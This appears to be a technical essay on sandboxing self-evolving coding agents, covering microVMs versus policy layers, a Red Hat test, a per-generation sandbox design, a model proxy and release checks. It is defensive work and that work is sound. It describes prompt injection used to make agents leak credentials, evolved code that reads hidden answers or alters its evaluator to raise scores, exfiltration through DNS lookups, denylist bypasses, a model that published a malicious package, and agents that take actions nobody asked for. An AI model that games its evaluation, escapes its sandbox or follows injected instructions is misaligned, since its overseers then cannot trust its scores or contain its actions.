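gVisor has to reproduce Linux's behaviour in its own code, and some programs rely on details that it lacks or handles differently. *Sandlock* (2026) mentions build tools as a particular problem, and coding agents use build tools constantly.

Compatibility has improved, however. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents, a web browser, a GPU model server and even Docker inside gVisor. They had to give Docker extra network permissions within the sandbox, and they gave one group of services fixed network addresses because the usual name lookups didn't work. An operator could make such changes once for a fixed set of benchmark tasks, but repeating them for an agent that works on a new project every day would be tedious.

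A microVM uses a real Linux kernel, so most software runs unchanged. *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* reports an exception on an Apple laptop. A component of a website build expected 4-kilobyte memory pages, but the sandbox used 16-kilobyte pages. The build produced all 354 web pages and then reported failure. In an evolutionary loop, an evaluator that checked only the exit code would have rejected a working version.

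Docker Sandboxes also has limited GPU support. Docker introduced it in August as an experimental feature for NVIDIA hardware on Linux, so the product could be unusable on many machines for work like the AI CUDA Engineer.

Once a microVM is running, it can be fast. The same author timed one image build at 104.6 seconds on the laptop and 88.6 seconds in the sandbox, and attributed the difference to normal variation. One pair of runs can't show that the overhead is zero, but it suggests that ordinary builds aren't much slower in the sandbox.

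MicroVMs take longer to start. *Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, which hardly matters before a six-hour generation. For a Python command that takes 50 milliseconds, *Sandlock* describes the overhead of containers and microVMs as disproportionate. In *Why MicroVMs*, Docker describes its cold starts as fast but gives no figures.

Small inconveniences can keep people from using a sandbox. In an informal survey for *SideKernel*, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran their agents in a sandbox. These users came largely from the author's contacts and university, so the percentage is only a rough indication.

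### Red Hat's experiment

Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026), by Eitan Geiger, compares three configurations on OpenShift, the company's platform for running containers. All three used the same coding agent, OpenCode, with the same container image and the same model, Gemma4-31b. Only the protection differed:

- **Separate kernel:** The agent ran in a microVM provided by Kata Containers. Nothing filtered its outgoing traffic.
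- **Policy:** The agent ran in a standard container with OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for restricting agents. OpenShell limited its files, system calls and network connections, and the only permitted destination was the model server.
- **Both:** The agent ran under OpenShell inside a Kata microVM.

The data-theft test was based on prompt injection. Geiger wrote a harmless code change with a message telling the agent to send its environment variables to another program on the cluster. The experiment then ran the sending command directly in each configuration, without involving the model. It therefore tested what happens after an agent has been fooled, which is the right thing to test in a sandbox.

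The kernel test used a publicly known flaw, present in Linux since 2017, that lets a program alter the kernel's temporary copy of a file the program should only be able to read. Containers from the same image can share that copy, so a change made in one may appear in another. Geiger tried to alter a harmless marker file in one container, then started a new container from the same image and checked whether the file had changed there too.

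| Attack | Separate kernel | Policy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets to another program | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Using the kernel flaw to alter another container's file | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

The microVM did not stop the data theft, because the agent used an ordinary network connection. A virtual machine with an open network is supposed to forward such traffic, and a stronger hypervisor would forward it too. OpenShell blocked the connection because the destination was not on its allowlist. It would have done so whether the command came from a prompt injection, a mistake or an evolved tool.

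OpenShell could not stop the kernel attack, even with all its protections active. It relies on the kernel to enforce its file and system-call limits, and the flaw was in the kernel itself. Its network rules had no effect because the attack sent no traffic.

In an evolutionary loop, the orchestrator may well start the evolved agent and the evaluator from the same image on the same machine, since both need the same software. Evolved code could then use a kernel flaw like this one to alter a program that the evaluator was about to run, even without access to the evaluator's container. Giving each a separate kernel would protect the scores as well as the host.

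### How far Red Hat's result goes

Red Hat sells OpenShift, and the microVMs in the test came from its OpenShift sandboxed containers feature. An earlier Red Hat article had argued for combining that feature with OpenShell. Geiger chose one attack to suit each layer, so the combination predictably did best. But Red Hat published the configurations and scripts, so others can repeat the test, and the main finding follows from how the two controls work.

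Six results can't show how often either layer would fail. The article's table labels the successful kernel attack "host compromised", but Geiger demonstrated only that one container could change a file seen by another, and explained how an attacker might build on that. Installing the kernel fix would also have stopped this attack in the policy-only configuration. A separate kernel is most valuable before a fix exists or when an operator is slow to install it.

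The attack on the microVM failed because the system Kata uses to share files with the virtual machine left nothing for the attack to alter, so the experiment did not test the boundary between the two kernels. Red Hat argues that this boundary would have contained the damage anyway, which is probably correct.

### A policy that survives a compromised kernel

If the layers are combined and the program that enforces the policy runs in the same virtual machine as the agent, an attack on that machine's kernel could disable the program. The agent would still be inside the microVM, but it might have an unrestricted network connection. Red Hat acknowledges a similar risk for any security tool that shares a kernel with the program it controls.

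Docker Sandboxes avoids this by running the proxy on the host. Even if evolved code took over the microVM's kernel, it would still have to send its traffic through a proxy it does not control. This requires trusting the host, which is reasonable on an operator's own machine.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) drops that assumption. It puts the agent in one virtual machine and OpenShell's supervisor, which makes the policy decisions, in another. Special hardware protects each machine's memory from the other and from the host. All the agent's file and network requests go through the supervisor's machine, which also keeps the keys and logs. The policy should therefore still apply even if the agent takes complete control of its own virtual machine.

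The prototype ran on a small development board. File-system performance and the delay for short messages each worsened by less than 15%, but network throughput fell by 51–70%. Abdollahi and colleagues expect little effect on typical agent work. A loop that downloads large datasets in every generation would slow down more than one that mainly exchanges text with a model.

*Airlock* doesn't guarantee protection against misuse of services that the policy permits. If an agent may upload to a code repository, the supervisor can log the upload and keep the password hidden, but it can't determine whether the files should have been uploaded. For evolved code, it is usually simpler to block that connection and allow the agent to reach no outside service except the model provider.

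## What a sandbox for every generation requires

A separate kernel and a network proxy protect the host and outside services, but an evolutionary loop's scores and archive also need protection. The design below starts new sandboxes for every generation and destroys them afterwards. Evolved code runs only in the agent and test sandboxes.

| Part | What it holds | What it can connect to |
|---|---|---|
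| Orchestrator | Docker access, the archive, the sandbox settings and the log | The other parts |
| Model proxy | The model provider's API key and each generation's budget | The model provider |
| Installation sandbox | A list of package names and versions | A read-only package mirror |
| Agent sandbox | One version's code, its packages and the files for one job | The model proxy |
| Test sandbox | The agent's answer and the test inputs | Nothing |
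| Evaluator | The hidden answers | Nothing (the orchestrator sends it results) |

### Where to draw the line

The orchestrator runs outside every sandbox, and only it can use Docker or write to the archive. Long-lived keys stay with the orchestrator and the proxy it starts. OpenAI's *Migrate a Legacy Codebase with Sandbox Agents* recommends a similar division for ordinary coding agents. A trusted host process runs the harness and keeps the credentials, policy and audit records, while the sandbox receives only the workspace for the current task. The guide also describes the alternative of running the whole harness inside the sandbox, which puts orchestration and tool integration in the same environment as generated code.

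An evolutionary loop can't follow that advice exactly, because its harness is generated code. The harness has to run inside the sandbox, with only the orchestrator outside. Unlike an ordinary harness on the host, which can hold the model key, an evolved harness needs a way to call the model without the key.

Anthropic once ran Claude's generated code in a container that also held credentials. An attacker only had to use a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment variables, and could then start new, unrestricted sessions with the stolen tokens. Narrower token permissions would have relied on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, so Anthropic moved the tokens to where code in the sandbox couldn't access them.

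Keeping the run's state outside the sandbox also makes the sandbox disposable. According to OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, a run can continue after losing its container because the software restores the agent's state in a new one. For evolved code, restarting the generation from its parent is safer, because a snapshot taken after the code has run would also restore whatever the code changed.

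### A fixed image and declared inputs

Every generation starts from the same image, which the orchestrator identifies by its digest, a hash of the contents. A name such as `python:latest` could refer to a different image next week, and a change in the score might then come from the image rather than the evolved code.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives an example configuration for running generated code. The code runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities, can't change the system's files, and gets one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of scratch space. These limits suit a short script. A coding agent that builds large projects would need more, but the operator should still limit each resource.

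The orchestrator then copies in the parent's code and the files for the job. OpenAI's Agents SDK has a useful format for this, called a manifest, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) describes as a list of the files to mount, the output directories and any connected storage. If the orchestrator writes such a list for each job, the sandbox won't contain old scores or other branches of the archive unless someone adds them. Copying the files also avoids the writable host mount that HyperAgents uses.

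Like OpenClaw's settings and `devcontainer.json`, the manifest must stay out of evolved code's reach. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author. A harness that can edit its own manifest breaks that assumption.

### Keeping the answers away from the agent

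The agent sandbox receives a task's description and files but no tests or expected results. When the agent finishes, the orchestrator copies out its answer and destroys the sandbox, so no background process can survive into the evaluation.

If the answer is a number or a label, the evaluator can compare it with the correct one. A coding task is harder to evaluate because the evaluator has to run the answer. An ordinary test file contains the inputs and the expected results, so a program running beside it could read the expected results or alter the checking software.

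The design therefore runs the submitted program on the test inputs in a test sandbox, which saves the results. A separate evaluator, which never runs evolved code, compares them with the expected results. In the AI CUDA Engineer, this separation would have kept the reference answers out of the candidate's memory.

This split doesn't work for some tests. Many unit tests examine objects inside the running program, so the check has to run in the same process. Speed tests have a similar problem, since a precise timer has to run close to the code it measures. In these cases the orchestrator can supply a clean copy of the tests and cut off the network, but the operator should trust the scores less and confirm them on held-out tasks.

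*Sandlock*, a process-level sandbox for Linux, can give connected stages different permissions. In one example, the first stage reads a private file and passes its text to a second stage, which can't open the file itself. The same feature could separate an agent from its evaluator. *Sandlock* restricts what each stage can do but not what it passes on, so a compromised agent could still send the evaluator misleading results.

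The separation is worth testing before the first generation. Rashidi describes SandboxEval, which probes an evaluation framework for data leaks, unauthorized file changes and unwanted network access while it runs untrusted code. More simply, an operator could submit a fake agent that searches for answers without attempting the tasks. If it scores above chance, the answers are probably leaking.

### Reading the output as untrusted data

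Evolved code controls everything in its output folder, including file names and sizes. The orchestrator should apply these checks:

- **Timing:** Stop every process in the sandbox before reading, so that files can't change between a check and the copy.
- **Size:** Stop reading at a fixed limit, because one enormous log could fill the host's disk.
- **File type:** Accept ordinary files only. A symbolic link could lead the orchestrator to one of the host's own files.
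- **Format:** Use a data format such as JSON. Python's `pickle` format can run code when a program loads it.
- **Location:** Reject a patch that changes any file outside the harness.

Project settings can start programs on the host, as with devcontainers, so the orchestrator shouldn't run Git, tests or formatting tools on the new code. It should also ignore any score the candidate reports for itself.

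Logs need further care because the model that writes the next version will read them, and they may contain injected instructions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* suggests limiting their size, removing markup that attackers use to hide instructions, and labelling the text with its source. It describes these steps as hygiene that will not stop every injected instruction, so the model that reads the logs should run in a sandbox too.

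Red Hat follows a similar pattern for Claude agents on its platform. Each session gets its own sandbox without the API key, and files stay inside until someone explicitly extracts them. The software then destroys the sandbox.

### Calling the model without holding the key

The evolved harness sends its model requests to the proxy with a temporary token. Each call has five steps.

1. The orchestrator asks the proxy for a token that works from one sandbox, expires when the job's time runs out and has a spending limit.
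2. The harness sends a request and the token to the proxy's fixed local address.
3. The proxy checks the token, the sandbox it came from, the requested model and the remaining budget.
4. It removes any credentials in the request, adds the real key and forwards the request to the model provider.
5. It returns the reply and deducts the cost.

A leaked token is of little use because it works only briefly and only from its own sandbox. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that applies the same idea to subtasks and withdraws an agent's permissions as soon as each subtask ends. Otherwise, permissions can remain valid long after the agent needs them.

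The budget check must account for concurrent calls. If $1 remains and fifty requests arrive together, all fifty could pass a check that counts only past spending. The proxy should reserve the maximum possible cost of each call, then release whatever the call doesn't use. For example, a limit of $20 for writing a child and $1 for each of 60 tasks caps a generation at $80 and an 80-generation run at $6,400.

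*Containing the Autonomous Operator* also recommends a circuit breaker that stops an agent after repeated failures or refused requests. The paper describes runaway loops as the most likely harm in practice, because they don't require an attacker. The breaker belongs in the proxy or the orchestrator, where evolved code can't remove it.

The sandbox's network rule can then specify a single address and port. Rules based on domain names are more awkward because the addresses behind a name can change. On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, support for them depends on the cloud provider. Google limits each name to 50 addresses, while Amazon's built-in network policy doesn't support names.

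With a fixed address, the sandbox also doesn't need DNS lookups. The example network policy for agents in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* allows lookups of any name, which could let evolved code send out data by encoding it in the names it looks up. Docker Sandboxes had a flaw that allowed data to leak the same way.

The proxy has to inspect requests as well as forward them. Some model providers can search the web, run code or store files as part of a model call, so evolved code could reach other sites through its one connection. The proxy should accept only the request types and options that the experiment needs, which is stronger than blocking a list of forbidden options. Rashidi cites an automated test of 1,709 command denylists from GitHub, which found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass.

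### Installing packages, then cutting the network

Evolved code may need packages that aren't in the fixed image, and package managers normally need a network connection. In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) solved this problem with two-stage sandboxes, which they used to run code from millions of files and produce training data for language models.

During setup, the sandbox can reach package registries such as PyPI and npm through a proxy that handles name lookups and blocks every other domain. The package manager stores its downloads in temporary memory inside the sandbox.

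The system then ends every setup process and puts the main program in a new network namespace with no connections. A setup process left running would keep its old network access and could relay traffic for the main program through a shared file or local socket.

The other limits include 30 GB of memory, 30 processes and 30 seconds of processor time. Only the program's text output leaves the sandbox. Gupta and colleagues ran 288 sandboxes in parallel on 12 machines and produced about 1.3 million recorded executions using 5,430 libraries. They ran each file three times and discarded the roughly 75% that gave empty or inconsistent records. An evolutionary loop could check its tasks the same way, because a task that gives different results for the same answer would make selection partly random.

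This system would need a few changes to run an evolutionary loop. A processor-time limit doesn't stop a program that is waiting, so the orchestrator also needs a limit on elapsed time. Gupta and colleagues' sandboxes can read most of the host's files, which is tolerable when they output only text and the hosts contain no secrets. An evolved agent has a connection to a model, so its sandbox should contain only the files the agent needs.

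Evolved code should also not run during installation. The child can submit a list of package names and exact versions, and the orchestrator can install those packages in a separate sandbox and save the result as an image. Running the child's own installation script would give evolved code access to the registries. That access can be harmful even if the allowlist is short. Claude Mythos 5, for example, published a malicious package on PyPI. A read-only mirror allows downloads but not uploads, and limiting it to reviewed packages also blocks packages whose names a model has invented.

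The drawback is that an agent can't install a package halfway through a job. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents imported new packages after their first turn in 30.8% of 6,833 sessions. Including common packages in the base image would prevent many failures. For the rest, the log can record which package was missing, and a later version can add it to its list.

### The loop in pseudocode

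This example assumes that one base image contains the software for all the tasks.

```python
def run_in_sandbox(settings, image, files, job, budget=None):
    box = token = None
    try:
        box = create_sandbox(image, settings)   # memory, processor, disk, network
        check_isolation(box)                    # a failure here ends the experiment
        box.copy_in(files)
        if budget:
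            token = proxy.issue_token(box, budget, settings.max_seconds)
        box.run(job, token, timeout=settings.max_seconds)
        box.stop_all_processes()
        return box.copy_out("/output", settings.max_output_bytes)
    finally:                                    # runs after success or failure
        if box:
            box.destroy()
        if token:
            proxy.revoke(token)

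def score(child, task):
    try:
        answer = parse_answer(run_in_sandbox(
            SETTINGS.agent, child.image,
            [child.code, task.files], "attempt task", TASK_BUDGET))
        results = parse_results(run_in_sandbox(
            SETTINGS.test, BASE_IMAGE,
            [task.files, answer, task.test_inputs], "run tests"))
        return evaluator.compare(task.id, results)
    except CandidateError:                      # timeout, overspending, bad output
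        return 0

remove_leftover_sandboxes()

for generation in range(1, 81):
    parent = choose_parent(archive)
    log.append(generation, parent.id, parent.image, SETTINGS)
    try:
        child = parse_child(run_in_sandbox(
            SETTINGS.agent, parent.image,
            [parent.code, parent.task_logs], "write child", WRITE_BUDGET))
        child.image = install_packages(child.packages, SETTINGS.install)
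        scores = [score(child, task) for task in TASKS]
        archive.add(child, parent.id, scores)
        log.append(generation, "added", child.id, scores)
    except CandidateError as error:
        log.append(generation, "rejected", error)
```

A candidate that times out or returns a malformed file loses points or its place in the archive, and the loop continues. But the code stops the whole experiment if the isolation check fails, because every later generation would have the same fault.

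The program removes leftover sandboxes when it starts, as the change proposed for HyperAgents also does, in case someone killed the orchestrator before the `finally` block ran. The token expires by itself if the proxy never receives the instruction to revoke it.

The log records the exact image and settings for each generation. If the operator later finds that generations 30 to 45 had an open port, they can use the log to identify which scores to discard. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an append-only log that also contains every model call, tool call and result, so a whole run can be reconstructed from it. The proxy can supply the model calls for such a log, since all of them pass through it. Tool calls happen inside the evolved harness, so the harness's record of them is unverified.

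### What the extra start-ups cost

A simple formula estimates how much time a run spends starting sandboxes:

**generations × (1 + tasks) × start-up time ÷ parallel sandboxes**

Each generation needs one sandbox in which the parent writes the child, plus one for each task. A run with 80 generations and 60 tasks therefore needs 80 × 61 = 4,880 sandboxes. At an illustrative 0.2 seconds each, starting them one after another takes about 16 minutes. At 5 seconds each, it takes about 6.8 hours, or about 20 minutes if 20 sandboxes start in parallel.

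The 20-minute figure holds only if the starts divide evenly. If each generation waits for the previous one, the writing sandbox starts alone and the tasks follow in three batches of 20. At 5 seconds per round, four rounds in each of 80 generations take about 27 minutes. The pseudocode also uses a test sandbox for each task and an installation sandbox for each generation, which doubles the number of starts to 9,760.

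Published start-up times range from milliseconds to many seconds. The table shows how long the 4,880 starts would take, one after another, at some of these times. It includes Google Cloud benchmarks that Cross (2026) reports in *GKE Agent Sandbox Cuts RL Cold-Starts to Seconds*.

| Method | Start-up time | Total for 4,880 starts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level sandbox | About 6 ms | 29 seconds | *Sandlock* |
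| Firecracker microVM | About 100 ms | 8 minutes | *Sandlock* |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | 16 minutes | *Sandlock* |
| Rootless Docker | About 300 ms | 24 minutes | *Sandlock* |
| Memory snapshot with one large package loaded | 0.29–0.42 s | 24–34 minutes | Sivaraman and colleagues |
| Google's managed sandboxes, up to the first command | 1–9 s | 1.4–12.2 hours | Cross |
| Container image not yet on the machine, with three packages imported | 17.4 s | 23.6 hours | Sivaraman and colleagues |

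These figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different machines and measure different things. Some cover only the time until the sandbox starts, while others include loading packages or running a command. *Sandlock* tested only itself and standard Docker, so its other numbers are rough guides. *SpecBox* (2026) notes that snapshots can cut a microVM's boot time to milliseconds, but connecting the agent's tools and attaching its environment still take time.

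The slowest row is also the easiest to improve. Downloading and unpacking one layer of the image took 15.0 of its 17.4 seconds, and an orchestrator that uses a fixed image needs to download it only once per machine.

A memory snapshot saves more time by storing a sandbox that has already loaded its packages. Sivaraman and colleagues restored 50 snapshots and found that restoring one took roughly 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte. A 32 MB snapshot therefore takes about 0.4 seconds and a 1,000 MB one about 3.4 seconds. Leaving out a large package makes the snapshot faster to restore but can lose more time than it saves. In one example, a snapshot without PyTorch took 0.44 seconds to restore, but importing PyTorch from disk then took 14.8 seconds.

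The orchestrator should take the snapshot before any evolved code or temporary token enters the sandbox, because every copy restored from it starts with the same memory.

For most loops, start-up time is a weak argument against separate sandboxes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80-turn run took about two weeks, so even 6.8 hours of start-up time would have been around 2% of it. Start-up time matters more if a loop starts a sandbox for every command. *Sandlock* suits that pattern, but its sandboxes share the host's kernel, and the paper recommends a microVM for hostile code from several users. A sensible compromise is to put each job in a microVM and use process-level limits for the commands inside it.

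### Warm pools and Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

A warm pool hides the start-up delay by keeping some sandboxes running before anyone needs them. Agent Sandbox, an open-source addition to Kubernetes, provides one. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) describes its main pieces, and Kubernetes (2026) explains how the pool fits in:

- A `SandboxTemplate` sets the image, resource limits and initial security policy.
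- A `SandboxWarmPool` keeps sandboxes ready.
- A `SandboxClaim` asks for a sandbox based on a template.
- A `Sandbox` is the running environment that the agent receives.

This fits the design well because the operator writes the template and the orchestrator makes the claims. Evolved code can do neither as long as its sandbox contains no Kubernetes access token. Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* describes a similar arrangement for reinforcement learning, which keeps orchestration separate from the sandboxes and includes measures to stop sandboxed code from stealing cloud access tokens.

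Google made its managed version generally available on 20 May 2026. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, report that a warm pool can hand out 300 sandboxes per second per cluster, and that 90% of requests take at most 200 milliseconds. Handing out all 4,880 sandboxes at that rate would take about 16 seconds. Cross's figure of 1–9 seconds is longer because it measures the time until the agent's first command. In the same benchmarks, that time was previously 45–85 seconds, and the longest wait fell from 7.5 minutes to under 10 seconds.

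Idle sandboxes use memory that the operator may be paying for. Google's version can keep some of the reserve on suspended virtual machines, which cost less but take longer to become available. A loop that runs 20 tasks at a time needs only about 20 sandboxes in the pool.

Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes the project's purpose as running long-lived containers with a stable identity, and Google's version can suspend a sandbox and resume it later. An evolutionary loop needs short-lived sandboxes instead, so the orchestrator should delete each one after one job and never return it to the pool. It should also log the version of Agent Sandbox, which changes quickly. Kuo (2026), in *Agent Sandbox updates*, announced releases up to 0.4.3 on 1 May, less than three months after announcing version 0.1.1.

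Kubernetes adds a lot of complexity to a small experiment. Someone with one computer can get most of the same protection from microVMs and a short orchestrator script. Kubernetes makes more sense when a loop needs dozens of machines.

### Bad code in the archive

Even with a new sandbox for every generation, descendants can inherit bad code through the archive, but the log of parents makes the damage easier to repair. The operator can find every descendant of a bad version, stop choosing them as parents and retest any that seem worth keeping. Someone still has to notice the problem first. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* similarly regards the quality of the review as the control when agents propose subtly harmful changes.

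Evolved code can also misuse the connections it is allowed. It can put anything from its sandbox into a model request, so the tasks shouldn't contain private data. Some misuse won't look like an attack. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and none of the access-control papers in the survey addresses that problem.

### Using the winning agent outside the sandbox

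People usually run these experiments because they want to use the best agent, which means giving it access to real files and connections. The restrictions it was scored under may then no longer apply. Suppose its code tries to send usage statistics to an outside server and silently ignores the error when the sandbox blocks the connection. The attempt doesn't affect the score, so selection doesn't remove the code, and it would send the statistics if run on an ordinary laptop.

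The log of blocked operations is useful when deciding whether to release an agent. The operator should check it for entries from the winning agent and its ancestors, then find the code that attempted those operations. Someone should also read the full diff between the original harness and the winner, because a reviewer who reads one generation's patch at a time can miss a change made by several small edits together.

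A release test should use new tasks and the permissions the agent will have in production, with dummy files and accounts in place of real ones. Afterwards, the operator can sign the exact version tested and configure the production system to reject any other. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends this kind of signature check for the tools that agents use. A signature confirms that nobody has changed the approved version, though it doesn't make that version safe.

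The agent can then receive permissions gradually. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* divides an agent's tools into those that observe, those that propose a change and those that act. A newly released agent could start by reading a project and proposing patches for a person to review. It should keep its sandbox and model proxy during this period. Any further evolution should happen on a separate copy, because approval covers only the version that somebody tested.
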